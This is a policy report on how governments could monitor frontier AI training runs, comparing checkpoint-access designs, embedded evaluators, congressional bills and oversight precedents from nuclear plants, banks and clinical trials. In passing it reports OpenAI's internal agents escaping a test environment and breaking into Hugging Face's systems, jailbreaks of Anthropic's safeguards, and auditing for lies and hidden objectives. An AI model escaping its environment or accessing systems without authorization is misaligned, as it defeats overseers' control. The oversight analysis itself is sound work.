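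However, nobody knows whether government testers would have found the technique with more time. Anthropic didn't say in its account how long the Amazon researchers spent looking for it, or whether they began before the launch. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards even after the Amazon report, a longer CAISI review might well have been favorable.

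UK AISI's testers had also found a way around the safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic included this jailbreak in the system card it published on June 9. The public descriptions are too brief to compare the technique with Amazon's, but both involved finding and exploiting software flaws. The launch went ahead despite UK AISI's jailbreak, while Amazon's led to a worldwide shutdown within days. Officials may have had good reasons for treating them differently, such as undisclosed evidence. But if the government and the developer haven't agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to stop a release, more testing may only produce more findings that they disagree about.

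Anthropic acknowledged this gap and began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it.

Earlier access to the model alone would probably not have exposed the weakness, because the dispute was about the safeguards around the model. Anthropic doubled the staff working on those safeguards in the month before launch. A tester who received a checkpoint 90 days before the launch, on March 11, could have measured its hacking skills but probably could not have tested the safeguards that the public would get.

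After the dispute, Anthropic promised US government partners "expanded early access" to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with Anthropic technical staff to help during testing. It did not say how many days of access they would get.

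## What would continuous access to checkpoints involve?

Government testers usually get a model near the end of post-training or later. With continuous access, officials or evaluators working for them would look at the model repeatedly while it was still in training. The table lists five designs from least to most access, starting with a stream of numbers from the developer and ending with a copy of the model's weights on a government computer.

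| Design | What the government would learn | Who would pay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live loss and compute figures | How far the run has got, and when something goes wrong | Developer, very little | Rivals could learn how efficient the developer's methods are |
| Developer's own tests at fixed intervals of compute | How certain abilities are growing | Developer, mostly staff time | A leaked result could tell a thief which checkpoint to steal |
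| Remote queries to scheduled checkpoints | Answers to the testers' own questions | Developer for chips, government for testers | An intruder could misuse the connection |
| Evaluators inside the company | What the model does, and how staff respond to it | Developer or government, depending on who hires them | Evaluators see secrets that have nothing to do with safety |
| Transfer of weights to the government | Whatever tests of the model itself can show | Government, including for chips | There is one more copy to steal |

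### Figures and test results from the developer

A live feed would consist of numbers the developer already records, such as the loss, the learning rate and the number of chips in use. Unlike a report at the end of training, it would include events that later disappear from the record, such as the loss spikes on the K2 flagship's discarded branches.

Officials could not tell from the loss feed what the model could do, because loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. The feed also has some commercial value. A thief who intercepted it couldn't run the model, but a rival could use it to work out how much progress the developer was getting from each unit of compute. Sending only a daily average would reveal less but would hide short spikes in the loss.

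Test results are more useful to a government. The European Code of Practice already lets developers schedule lighter tests at set amounts of training compute, though they can keep the results to themselves until the model goes on the market. A stricter rule could require developers to send each result to the government within days. With a test after every 10^26 operations, officials would learn about the example run's abilities in February, March and April instead of on July 29.

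A schedule based only on compute could miss post-training entirely, however. If the example run uses a fifth of its chips for post-training, it ends at about 3.9 × 10^26 operations, so the test scheduled for 4 × 10^26 never happens. The last test would take place on about April 17, and the government would hear nothing about post-training, which is when OpenAI noticed Astra's hacking skills. Testing every 10^25 operations would mean a test about every two weeks in post-training but every three days in pretraining. Switching to a calendar schedule when post-training begins would be simpler.

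Automated tests need little computing. Suppose that a set of 1,000 tasks allows ten attempts at each, and that the model generates a million tokens per attempt. At two operations per active parameter per token, a model with 10^12 active parameters would need:

2 × 10^12 × 10^10 tokens = 2 × 10^22 operations

That is less than 1% of what the example run uses in a day. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, the tests would occupy the whole cluster for only about an hour and a half. The larger expense is skilled people to write the tests and interpret the results. Trials with human experts, such as those Anthropic uses in its biological weapons evaluations, would be hard to repeat every month.

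The developer would still choose the tests, and it could choose ones that show its model in a good light.

### Remote queries

Testers can ask their own questions if the developer loads a checkpoint on its own chips and gives them access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside evaluations have worked this way. Some covered checkpoints of unreleased models or the best models a developer was using internally. Continuous access would therefore mean running the same kind of evaluation much earlier and more often.

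Early checkpoints need some preparation before testing. A model fresh from pretraining may continue a question instead of answering it, so the developer would have to briefly train a copy to follow instructions, or let the testers do so. Otherwise, a low score could simply mean that the model didn't follow the test's instructions.

API access carries some risk, even though the parameters never leave the developer's machines. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists research in which people used an API to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train a copy on its answers. Government testers have little reason to do this, but someone who stole their login might. A limit on queries would help, since the hypothetical test above uses ten billion tokens, 0.5% of the two trillion in the earlier distillation example. Copying one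 narrow skill might take far fewer than two trillion, so a limit wouldn't stop every theft.

Goyal and colleagues also measured how much auditors gain from looking inside a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three things: how much of the model's internal calculations each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor itself was. The results depended on the job:

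- To estimate whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access did.
- To detect a developer passing off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another, internal access was decisive.
- To detect lies by language models, auditors benefited greatly from seeing one layer of internal calculations, while seeing further layers added little.

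The second result is the most relevant to a government that suspects a developer of tampering with a test. But these results are weak evidence about frontier models. The experiments on groups and tampering used small classifiers, which are much simpler than language models, and the lie-detection test used models with at most 72 billion parameters. The results do suggest that a government and a developer could bargain over access, since a developer that refuses to reveal its model's internals could sometimes compensate by allowing more queries.

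Some evidence also favors deeper access. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only an API did not.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider using an API can't see whether staff have started using a checkpoint for their own research, or what they did after a worrying test result. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend "embedded assessments", in which evaluators use the developer's internal systems and documents and talk to its staff, usually in its offices.

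The proposal focuses on the risks of internal use and doesn't set a timetable for testing checkpoints. But under it, evaluators would look for deception and other worrying behavior throughout a model's life, and could use systems including training environments and internal models. An evaluator with those rights could presumably test a checkpoint whenever the developer's own safety staff could.

Working on site has a security advantage because the evaluators use the developer's machines, so no copy of the model has to leave the building. They can also investigate anything unexpected without negotiating new access. If the training loss jumped, for example, they could read the logs and ask an engineer about it the same day.

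Trade secrets are harder to protect. An evaluator may overhear plans for the next model or see an unrelated experiment on someone's screen. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them physically apart from work they don't need to see, and limiting what they can take out of the building. Developers could also vet evaluators and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Other industries with on-site inspectors use similar protections.

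Companies may also fear what the evaluators find, since evidence of misconduct could damage their reputation or lead to lawsuits. The proposed remedy is to agree beforehand on how to publish findings, what the company can redact, and what happens if a court demands the evidence. Standard contracts would reduce the burden on staff by shortening negotiations, and a liaison officer could deal with most requests.

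When a model changes every week, continuous assessment has an advantage over occasional visits because evaluators can watch a problem develop and check whether a correction keeps working. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter and to keep control of the text. The developer could redact sensitive passages but not merely embarrassing ones, and readers would learn whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

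A government might still hear about a problem late. Under the proposal, a senior employee reviews the findings, and serious or unresolved concerns go to the company's board or a similar body. Particularly serious concerns would go to a government body if these arrangements failed. Suppose an evaluator of the example run finds a dangerous skill on May 20, ten days before internal use begins. If the board takes two weeks to consider it, officials may hear only after staff have started using the model. A quarterly report on June 30 would reach them even later. A government that wanted warning before internal use would need the evaluator to have the right to contact it directly.

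### What the pilots allowed

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic examining part of its system for monitoring the AI agents that work inside the company, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. But the assessment didn't examine a model still in training, and three weeks would cover only about a ninth of the example run.

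The next assessment came after OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In July and August, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only outside investigation, and it was limited to seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report.

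Charnock and colleagues add that the researchers had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because there was so much material. These terms might have been reasonable for a quick investigation of a single event, but they would be an inadequate model for visibility into a training run in progress, because a checkpoint inspection differs from a records check mainly in letting inspectors query the model.

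In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so an outsider with internal data could correct a developer's own account.

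The public can't check the correction very well, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible reason for withholding it from competitors, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a government that can keep secrets. Regulators could receive the full report while the public got the redacted one.

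No government had continuous access to checkpoints in any of these cases. The nearest documented examples are UK AISI's tests of early checkpoints of Mythos 5 and Anthropic's sharing of models from several stages of development. In both, government researchers received particular versions at particular times, and nothing in the public accounts suggests they had a standing right to see later ones. CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings, so it may have had more access than the public knows.

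Developers have since promised more. Charnock and colleagues report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, considers independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas so far, but he argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation can require them at every company.

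### Giving the government the weights

A government with its own copy of a checkpoint could fine-tune it, study its internal calculations and run tests without revealing them to the developer. After the transfer, it would not need the developer's chips or cooperation for this work. It still wouldn't have the run's logs, so officials would have to ask the developer about events during the run, such as why staff had restarted training.

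The government would need chips and staff to run the model. With 1,000 chips like those in the example run, the hypothetical set of tests would take about 14 hours if the chips ran as efficiently as in training, or six days if they ran a tenth as efficiently. Sending a two-terabyte checkpoint over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take only about 27 minutes, and a thief with the same connection could copy it just as quickly.

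Any second copy adds to the risk of theft. Suppose that over the course of a run, the developer's site has a 5% chance of losing the file to a thief. If a government site has the same chance, and the two risks are independent, the probability that at least one of them loses it is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 9.8%

Even if the government site is much safer, with a 1% chance, the total is still about 6%. A transfer could reduce the risk only if the government also helped the developer improve its own security.

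Supporters of a transfer can point out that governments have more experience with secrets than AI companies do. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists secure computing environments, classified intelligence, and expertise in biological and nuclear defense among the federal government's unique capabilities. Belfield noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no AI company then met the third of RAND's five security levels. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the most capable states.

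The developer would also lose control over how officials used the model. A military or intelligence agency might want a checkpoint with strong hacking skills for its own operations. The law could forbid such use, but the developer could not easily detect a violation.

Most tests don't require transferring the model's weights to the government, because government staff can work at the developer's site or query the checkpoint remotely. If the developer needs to keep its weights secret and the government needs to keep its tests secret, they could use the confidential computing that UK AISI has piloted with Anthropic. Transferring the weights is most justified when officials think the developer is tampering with tests, or when a test uses information too sensitive to bring into a private company at all.

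### Notice, assessment, approval

Access to checkpoints tells a government about a run that has already begun. Belfield proposes building up powers over the period before it as well. (The paper's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it takes as models for international institutions.) Its plan for domestic regulation becomes stricter as models become more capable:

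1. The developer notifies the government that it plans a frontier run.
2. It also submits a risk assessment before starting, perhaps in the form of a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. This would cover the abilities and risks it expects, its security measures and its plans for testing. Outside assessors could review it.
3. The regulator has to approve the run. If the regulator isn't satisfied that the risks are low enough, the run doesn't go ahead.

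Independent tests would then continue throughout training. Belfield expects government institutes to need structured access to the model, and perhaps its weights, to run these tests. Eventually regulators could also decide whether the developer may release the finished model, and could demand further tests or more post-training first.

Nuclear regulators already require safety cases, and governments must approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments in advance. To make AI developers comply, Belfield would require them to join the scheme before they could accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

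Belfield thinks the extra burden would be small, because companies plan frontier runs carefully anyway and each carried out only one or two in 2024. Sharing an existing plan takes little work, but waiting for an answer might be a larger burden. If the developer of the example run left its chips idle during a 30-day review, it would lose about 10^26 operations of training, more than a quarter of its planned pretraining. It could avoid most of that loss by applying early or giving the chips other work, but a company that changed its plans late could do neither.

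Approval also depends on forecasts, which are unreliable for abilities that smaller models lack. A regulator could therefore approve a plan in January that omitted the finished model's most dangerous skill. Checkpoint tests could partly correct this if approval were conditional. For example, the regulator might approve only pretraining in January, then decide about reinforcement learning in late April after seeing tests of the pretrained model.

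The scheme assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case for it by making large runs harder for a government to find.

### Three bills in Congress

Lawmakers have begun to propose something similar. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Three proposals from 2026 go further in different ways. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on December 4, compares them.

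All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to organize evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests | When | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal or external deployment | Commerce can block release and, in an emergency, order a halt; CAISI can limit the pace of development |
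| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Before release | The developer needs approval to release the model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Yearly audit in the July version | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to continuous access. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

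Because SAFE covers internal deployment, the example run would have to be tested before May 30, during post-training. That is 60 days earlier than a rule triggered by release would require. The rule's effect would depend on how the final text defined internal deployment. Researchers try out checkpoints constantly, and if the definition excluded such trials, a developer could call weeks of real use an experiment.

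The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A single test before deployment would not be enough to enforce a limit on growth, because calculating a rate requires at least two measurements. Evaluators already working inside the company could take these measurements from successive checkpoints.

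MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, has the strictest release requirements. For the example run, the approval would have to come by July 29, but the developer could train the model and use it internally before then. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised an older proposal called the FRONTIER Act. The original July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, names Jay Obernolte as the member introducing it. He co-led that version with Trahan but has not formally joined the new one. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, described the July bill as mainly about visibility. The bill would have required any developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports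 and report incidents. Larger developers, with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have had to register with the government, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit.

The July version had unusually detailed rules for emergency orders. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, a thousand times the maximum fine under Commerce's 2024 proposal. Federal officials could have restricted a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. That would presumably have prevented another unexplained export-control letter like the one that shut down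 Fable 5, at least when officials cited such a risk.

### Who should do the testing?

The bills differ on whether government staff or private organizations should evaluate models. Government evaluators could use classified information and would have no obligations to the developer. Private evaluators may be quicker to hire, and METR has already shown that they can do useful work inside a developer. But the developers had agreed to the terms of the pilots, and a verification organization that depends on developers for income would have reason to avoid offending them.

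*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), suggests that the government do the assessments at first, arguing that a market for independent private assessors does not yet exist and will take time to develop. As that market develops, the government could hand over more of the work, but it would have to approve the assessors and keep its own power to act. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. They objected that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow.

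ARI has also asked for information that a checkpoint can't provide. Its August blueprint, ARI (2026), calls for federal visibility into the models that developers use internally and the growing automation of their research. In October, the group proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track that use, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, one of its sponsors.

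A test in May can show that the example model is good at AI research, but not whether it is already designing its successor, which would make the next run faster or more capable than officials expected. Disclosing how the model is used in research would also be less intrusive than handing over checkpoints. However, the METR assessment suggests that companies regard detailed evidence of acceleration as one of their most valuable secrets, so they might resist disclosure just as strongly.

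None of these bills will bring checkpoint access soon. Any that the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Under the SAFE draft, the emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, and they give no comparable delay for the other two bills. If the president signed the draft on January 20, 2027, the government's evaluators might not start work until July 2028. By then, a developer could complete two runs as long as the example run and most of a third.

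## What do resident inspectors and clinical trial monitoring boards show?

Governments place inspectors inside nuclear plants and large banks, and many large clinical trials have an outside board that reviews the results while the trial is still running. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedding evaluators in AI companies. Inspectors and examiners have sometimes failed despite excellent access, and official inquiries have explained why.

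### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial reactors. Its inspectors used to travel from five regional offices and spent about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to *Is It Working*, an early review of the inspection program. In 1974, the government began a two-year trial in which two inspectors relocated to cover four sites. After a 1977 study, the commissioners approved resident inspectors, starting with 20 sites. The NRC dates the full program to 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

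Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the company has fixed the problems it recorded. Employees can bring safety concerns to them directly. Federal rules require plant owners to give inspectors what the NRC calls "unfettered access". In an early report to Congress, the NRC said residents work without an escort and fetch documents themselves. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had much less freedom.

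Congress worried that one resident inspector might not know enough about every part of a plant, and that daily contact with its staff might erode the inspector's objectivity. The NRC sends specialists from its regional offices to help fill gaps in residents' knowledge. To protect objectivity, it moves residents after at most seven years, discourages them from socializing with plant employees, and makes them disclose existing relationships. The industry pays for most of this through fees, but the money goes to the agency, so a company can't cut the salary of an inspector it dislikes.

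A resident inspector who finds a serious problem tells the plant's operators and the NRC's management, and the agency decides whether to act. It can order changes, suspend a license or revoke it. By 2004, it had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in 28 years, after finding control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987. Some rules also require a company to shut down its own reactor, for example within 36 hours of finding a leak in the barrier that holds the cooling water.

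Inspection hours can fall even when inspectors remain on site. The NRC estimated that its basic program took 2,165 hours per site each year in 2000 and, more recently, about 2,000. In March 2026, the commission voted for changes that, combined with other measures, cut those hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency cited the industry's improved performance. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that the changes are still based on having at least two residents at every operating reactor. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately studied the combined effect of its many reforms on safety and independent oversight.

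### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a steel cap more than six inches thick covers the reactor vessel. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked tubes in the cap found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the steel to a thin inner lining that was not designed to hold the pressure. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* notes that the workers found the cavity by chance. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

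The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, although two resident inspectors worked at the plant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an inquiry by the investigative arm of Congress, found that they had known about several warning signs:

- Unexplained leakage of cooling water had risen from about 0.06 gallons per minute to between 0.15 and 0.25.
- Workers cleaned acid deposits off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The coolers had seldom needed cleaning before.
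- Acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust.
- In 2000, a company official reportedly showed one of the inspectors photographs of rust-colored acid on the reactor cap. The inspector didn't remember them but said that he wouldn't have considered them significant at the time.

The inspectors didn't know these signs could mean corrosion of the cap, and they assumed the company understood the leaks and would fix them. The leakage was also well below the NRC's limit of one gallon per minute. The company later estimated that the leak that did the damage was 0.025 gallons per minute, a fortieth of the limit.

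Specialists elsewhere in the NRC might have recognized the danger, but the information didn't reach them. From 2000, the agency's inspection reports covered only issues of more than minor significance, so they stopped mentioning the leaks and deposits. The NRC also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer and gave it less attention. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, the task force later made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two.

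*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations panel's account of something similar at OpenAI during the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026, but the company didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In the example run, a two-month delay would last from the start of internal use until release.

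### The shutdown order that the NRC dropped

The NRC had another chance to catch the problem in 2001, after large cracks turned up in similar tubes at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. In August, the agency asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. A thorough inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel Davis-Besse anyway.

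By mid-September, NRC staff had concluded that waiting would violate four of the agency's five safety principles, and they later decided that it probably violated the fifth too. The agency drafted a shutdown order. In late November, it told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to avoid it. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to lower the reactor's temperature slightly, assign someone to start emergency cooling if needed, and shut down by February 16. The NRC accepted within days, though one of its officials called the measures "window dressing".

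The NRC based its decision partly on a calculation. It put the yearly chance of a tube breaking loose and causing a major leak at about 2%, and the chance of such a leak damaging the core at 0.27%:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 5.4 × 10^−5, or about 1 in 18,500 per year

GAO's consultants found that the calculation had serious flaws and underestimated the risk. Even so, the result was higher than the NRC normally accepted.

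The NRC also believed that it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, although every other reactor from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks. GAO called this a Catch-22, because the agency could get that proof only by shutting the reactor down. The NRC had no guidance on how much evidence was enough, so it adapted the rules it used for license changes. Its inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found no records to settle the matter.

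Better training might have helped the resident inspectors recognize the corrosion, but it would have helped the officials who handled the shutdown order less, because they already suspected a hazard and chose to wait. An AI regulator could fail in the same way if it had a worrying result from a checkpoint test but no rule for acting on incomplete evidence. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC thought its existing guidance was sufficient. The NRC also rejected a proposal to look for early signs of declining safety in how companies operate, because it thought this would involve regulators in running the plants.

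### Examiners inside banks

Large US banks also have government examiners working in their offices. In 2012, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. That year, traders in the bank's London office lost at least $6.2 billion on complex bets on corporate debt.

After an investigation, a Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that the traders' portfolio had roughly tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion, in the first three months of 2012. The bank had left important information about the portfolio out of its routine reports and had answered examiners' questions with general assurances. The examiners had also failed to notice when regular data went missing and hadn't investigated repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits. The trading unit exceeded its limits and warning levels more than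 330 times in the first four months of 2012.

The examiners therefore had desks in the building but still depended on the bank to tell them what it was doing. Evaluators at an AI company would have the same problem if they relied on its summaries and had no direct access to its logs and job scheduler.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the precedent requires more than placing supervisors inside a company. They say bank supervision works because the bank doesn't pay its supervisor directly, everyone knows how a question can escalate to an order, and the supervisor can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. They think Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators lacks all three features. Three members of the group have a commercial interest in such oversight because they work on tools for reviewing decisions, but it is easy to verify that the plan lacks these powers.

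Supervisors with strong powers can also fail to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. The Swiss regulator had expressed concerns for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest. The regulator said afterward that its toolkit needed strengthening.

### How a trial's monitoring board sees unfinished results

A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to receive either the new treatment or a placebo or the usual care. Often neither the patients nor their doctors know who is in which group. The company or agency responsible for the trial, called the sponsor, usually doesn't see the results for each group until the trial ends.

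A data monitoring board typically has several doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist. Members should not work for the sponsor or have a significant financial interest in the result. A separate statistician compares the trial groups and presents the figures to the board in a closed meeting.

The sponsor does not see how the treatments compare while the trial is running, because staff who knew that a drug was doing slightly better might recruit different patients, change what they measure, or stop while the results looked good. A monitoring board has to check the results, because a trial should not keep giving patients a treatment that is killing them. Before the board compares any results, it agrees with the sponsor on when it will look and what would justify stopping.

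### Why the stopping rule comes first

Boards need special rules because checking the data repeatedly produces more false alarms. A common way to compare two groups is to calculate z, the difference between them divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. If the treatment does nothing, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 5% of the time, so a board that checks once and uses these limits has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

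If a monitoring board tests the data five times at the 5% level, after equal amounts of new data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. This is lower than the roughly 23% (1 − 0.95^5) that five independent tests would give, because each test includes all the data from earlier ones.

In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that start very high and fall as data accumulates. For five looks, the limit at look k is:

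z_k = 2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | Share of the data | Limit on z | Chance of a false alarm at this look alone | Size of difference needed, compared with the last look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 5 times |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% | 1.25 times |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% | Same |

The chance of a false alarm over all five looks is again 5%. The percentages in the table add up to more than 5% because the same chance fluctuation can cross the limit at several looks.

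Suppose a trial plans to enroll 1,000 patients per group and looks at the results after every 200 per group. At the first look, 50 patients have died in one group and 30 in the other, which is 25% against 15%. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so z is 10/4 = 2.5. That exceeds 1.96 but is far below the first look's limit of 4.56, so the trial continues. If the death rates are the same at the second look, the standard error has fallen to about 2.8 points and z is about 3.5, which exceeds that look's limit of 3.23. The board then has good reason to recommend stopping.

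Boards also use judgment. They consider side effects and results from other trials, and they often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why it matters to review results while a trial is still running. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting the drugs to prevent sudden death. The trial compared such drugs with a placebo. In April 1989, when patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months, its monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide.

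The board had seen more deaths among patients taking the drugs. The preliminary results, published that August, showed 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 among 725 on the placebo, or 7.7% against 3.0%. A simple calculation gives a z-score of about 3.9 for the difference. Individual doctors could not easily have noticed the danger, since heart attack survivors often die of heart problems anyway, and it became visible only when someone compared the groups.

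### How well does the comparison fit AI training?

A monitoring board has an agreed measure of harm, and in this case it could count deaths. A model in training usually hasn't hurt anyone, so evaluators have to measure abilities that might lead to harm and then argue about how much they matter. The dispute over Fable 5 showed that this can be difficult even for a finished model. Nuclear inspectors also have to rely on indirect signs, and the leak rate at Davis-Besse looked acceptable partly because the limit was set too high to flag the leak that mattered.

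Blinding is harder to copy because an AI developer knows far more about its model than any evaluator does, whereas a trial's sponsor knows less about the interim results than the board. A government could reduce that advantage by running secret tests and withholding the scores from the staff who train the model, which would also make it harder for those staff to train the model to pass. But if the tests revealed a danger, the government would have to tell the developer enough to fix it.

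Independence depends on who appoints and pays the evaluators. Sponsors usually pay their monitoring boards, but members generally have careers elsewhere and serve part-time. Private AI evaluators may depend on developers for their income. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no developer pays its own evaluators. Term limits like the NRC's might be harder to adopt in a field with few experts, because many of them have worked for a developer or may want to.

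AI training also moves faster than most of what these institutions oversee. The corrosion at Davis-Besse developed over years, and a trial board may meet only every few months. A board that met every six months might see the example run only once. The JPMorgan portfolio changed at a pace closer to that of AI training, and the examiners didn't recognize its growth in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. They also propose that developers decide in advance which checks must finish before the next major step. They acknowledge that a review can finish on time and still be wrong.

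Fixing a threshold in advance is easier to transfer to AI. A developer and a regulator could agree in January that the developer will pause training if a checkpoint completes a certain simulated cyberattack in at least half of its attempts. Neither side could reinterpret the result after seeing it. They would also have to agree on the number of attempts, because a model whose true success rate is 60% would fall below half about 17% of the time with ten attempts, but less than 2% of the time with a hundred. In 2001, the NRC had no rule of this kind to tell officials in advance how to act on uncertain evidence.

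Clinical trial monitoring boards usually only recommend whether to stop a trial, and the sponsor decides. Sponsors have strong reasons to listen, partly because the US Food and Drug Administration can suspend a trial itself. Embedded AI evaluators have no comparable regulator behind them by default. Stopping a training run is also less final than stopping a trial, because someone could still use the saved checkpoint.

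Of the monitoring boards' methods, the statistical ones transfer least well to AI training runs. Random assignment lets a board calculate how often chance alone would produce a given difference between the groups. A checkpoint test has no randomly assigned control group, and its tasks are not a random sample of what criminals might try. Running the same tasks a thousand times gives a precise success rate on those tasks but reveals little about a different attack. The model also changes between tests, so the results from March and April come from different models and can't simply be combined like data from successive groups of patients.

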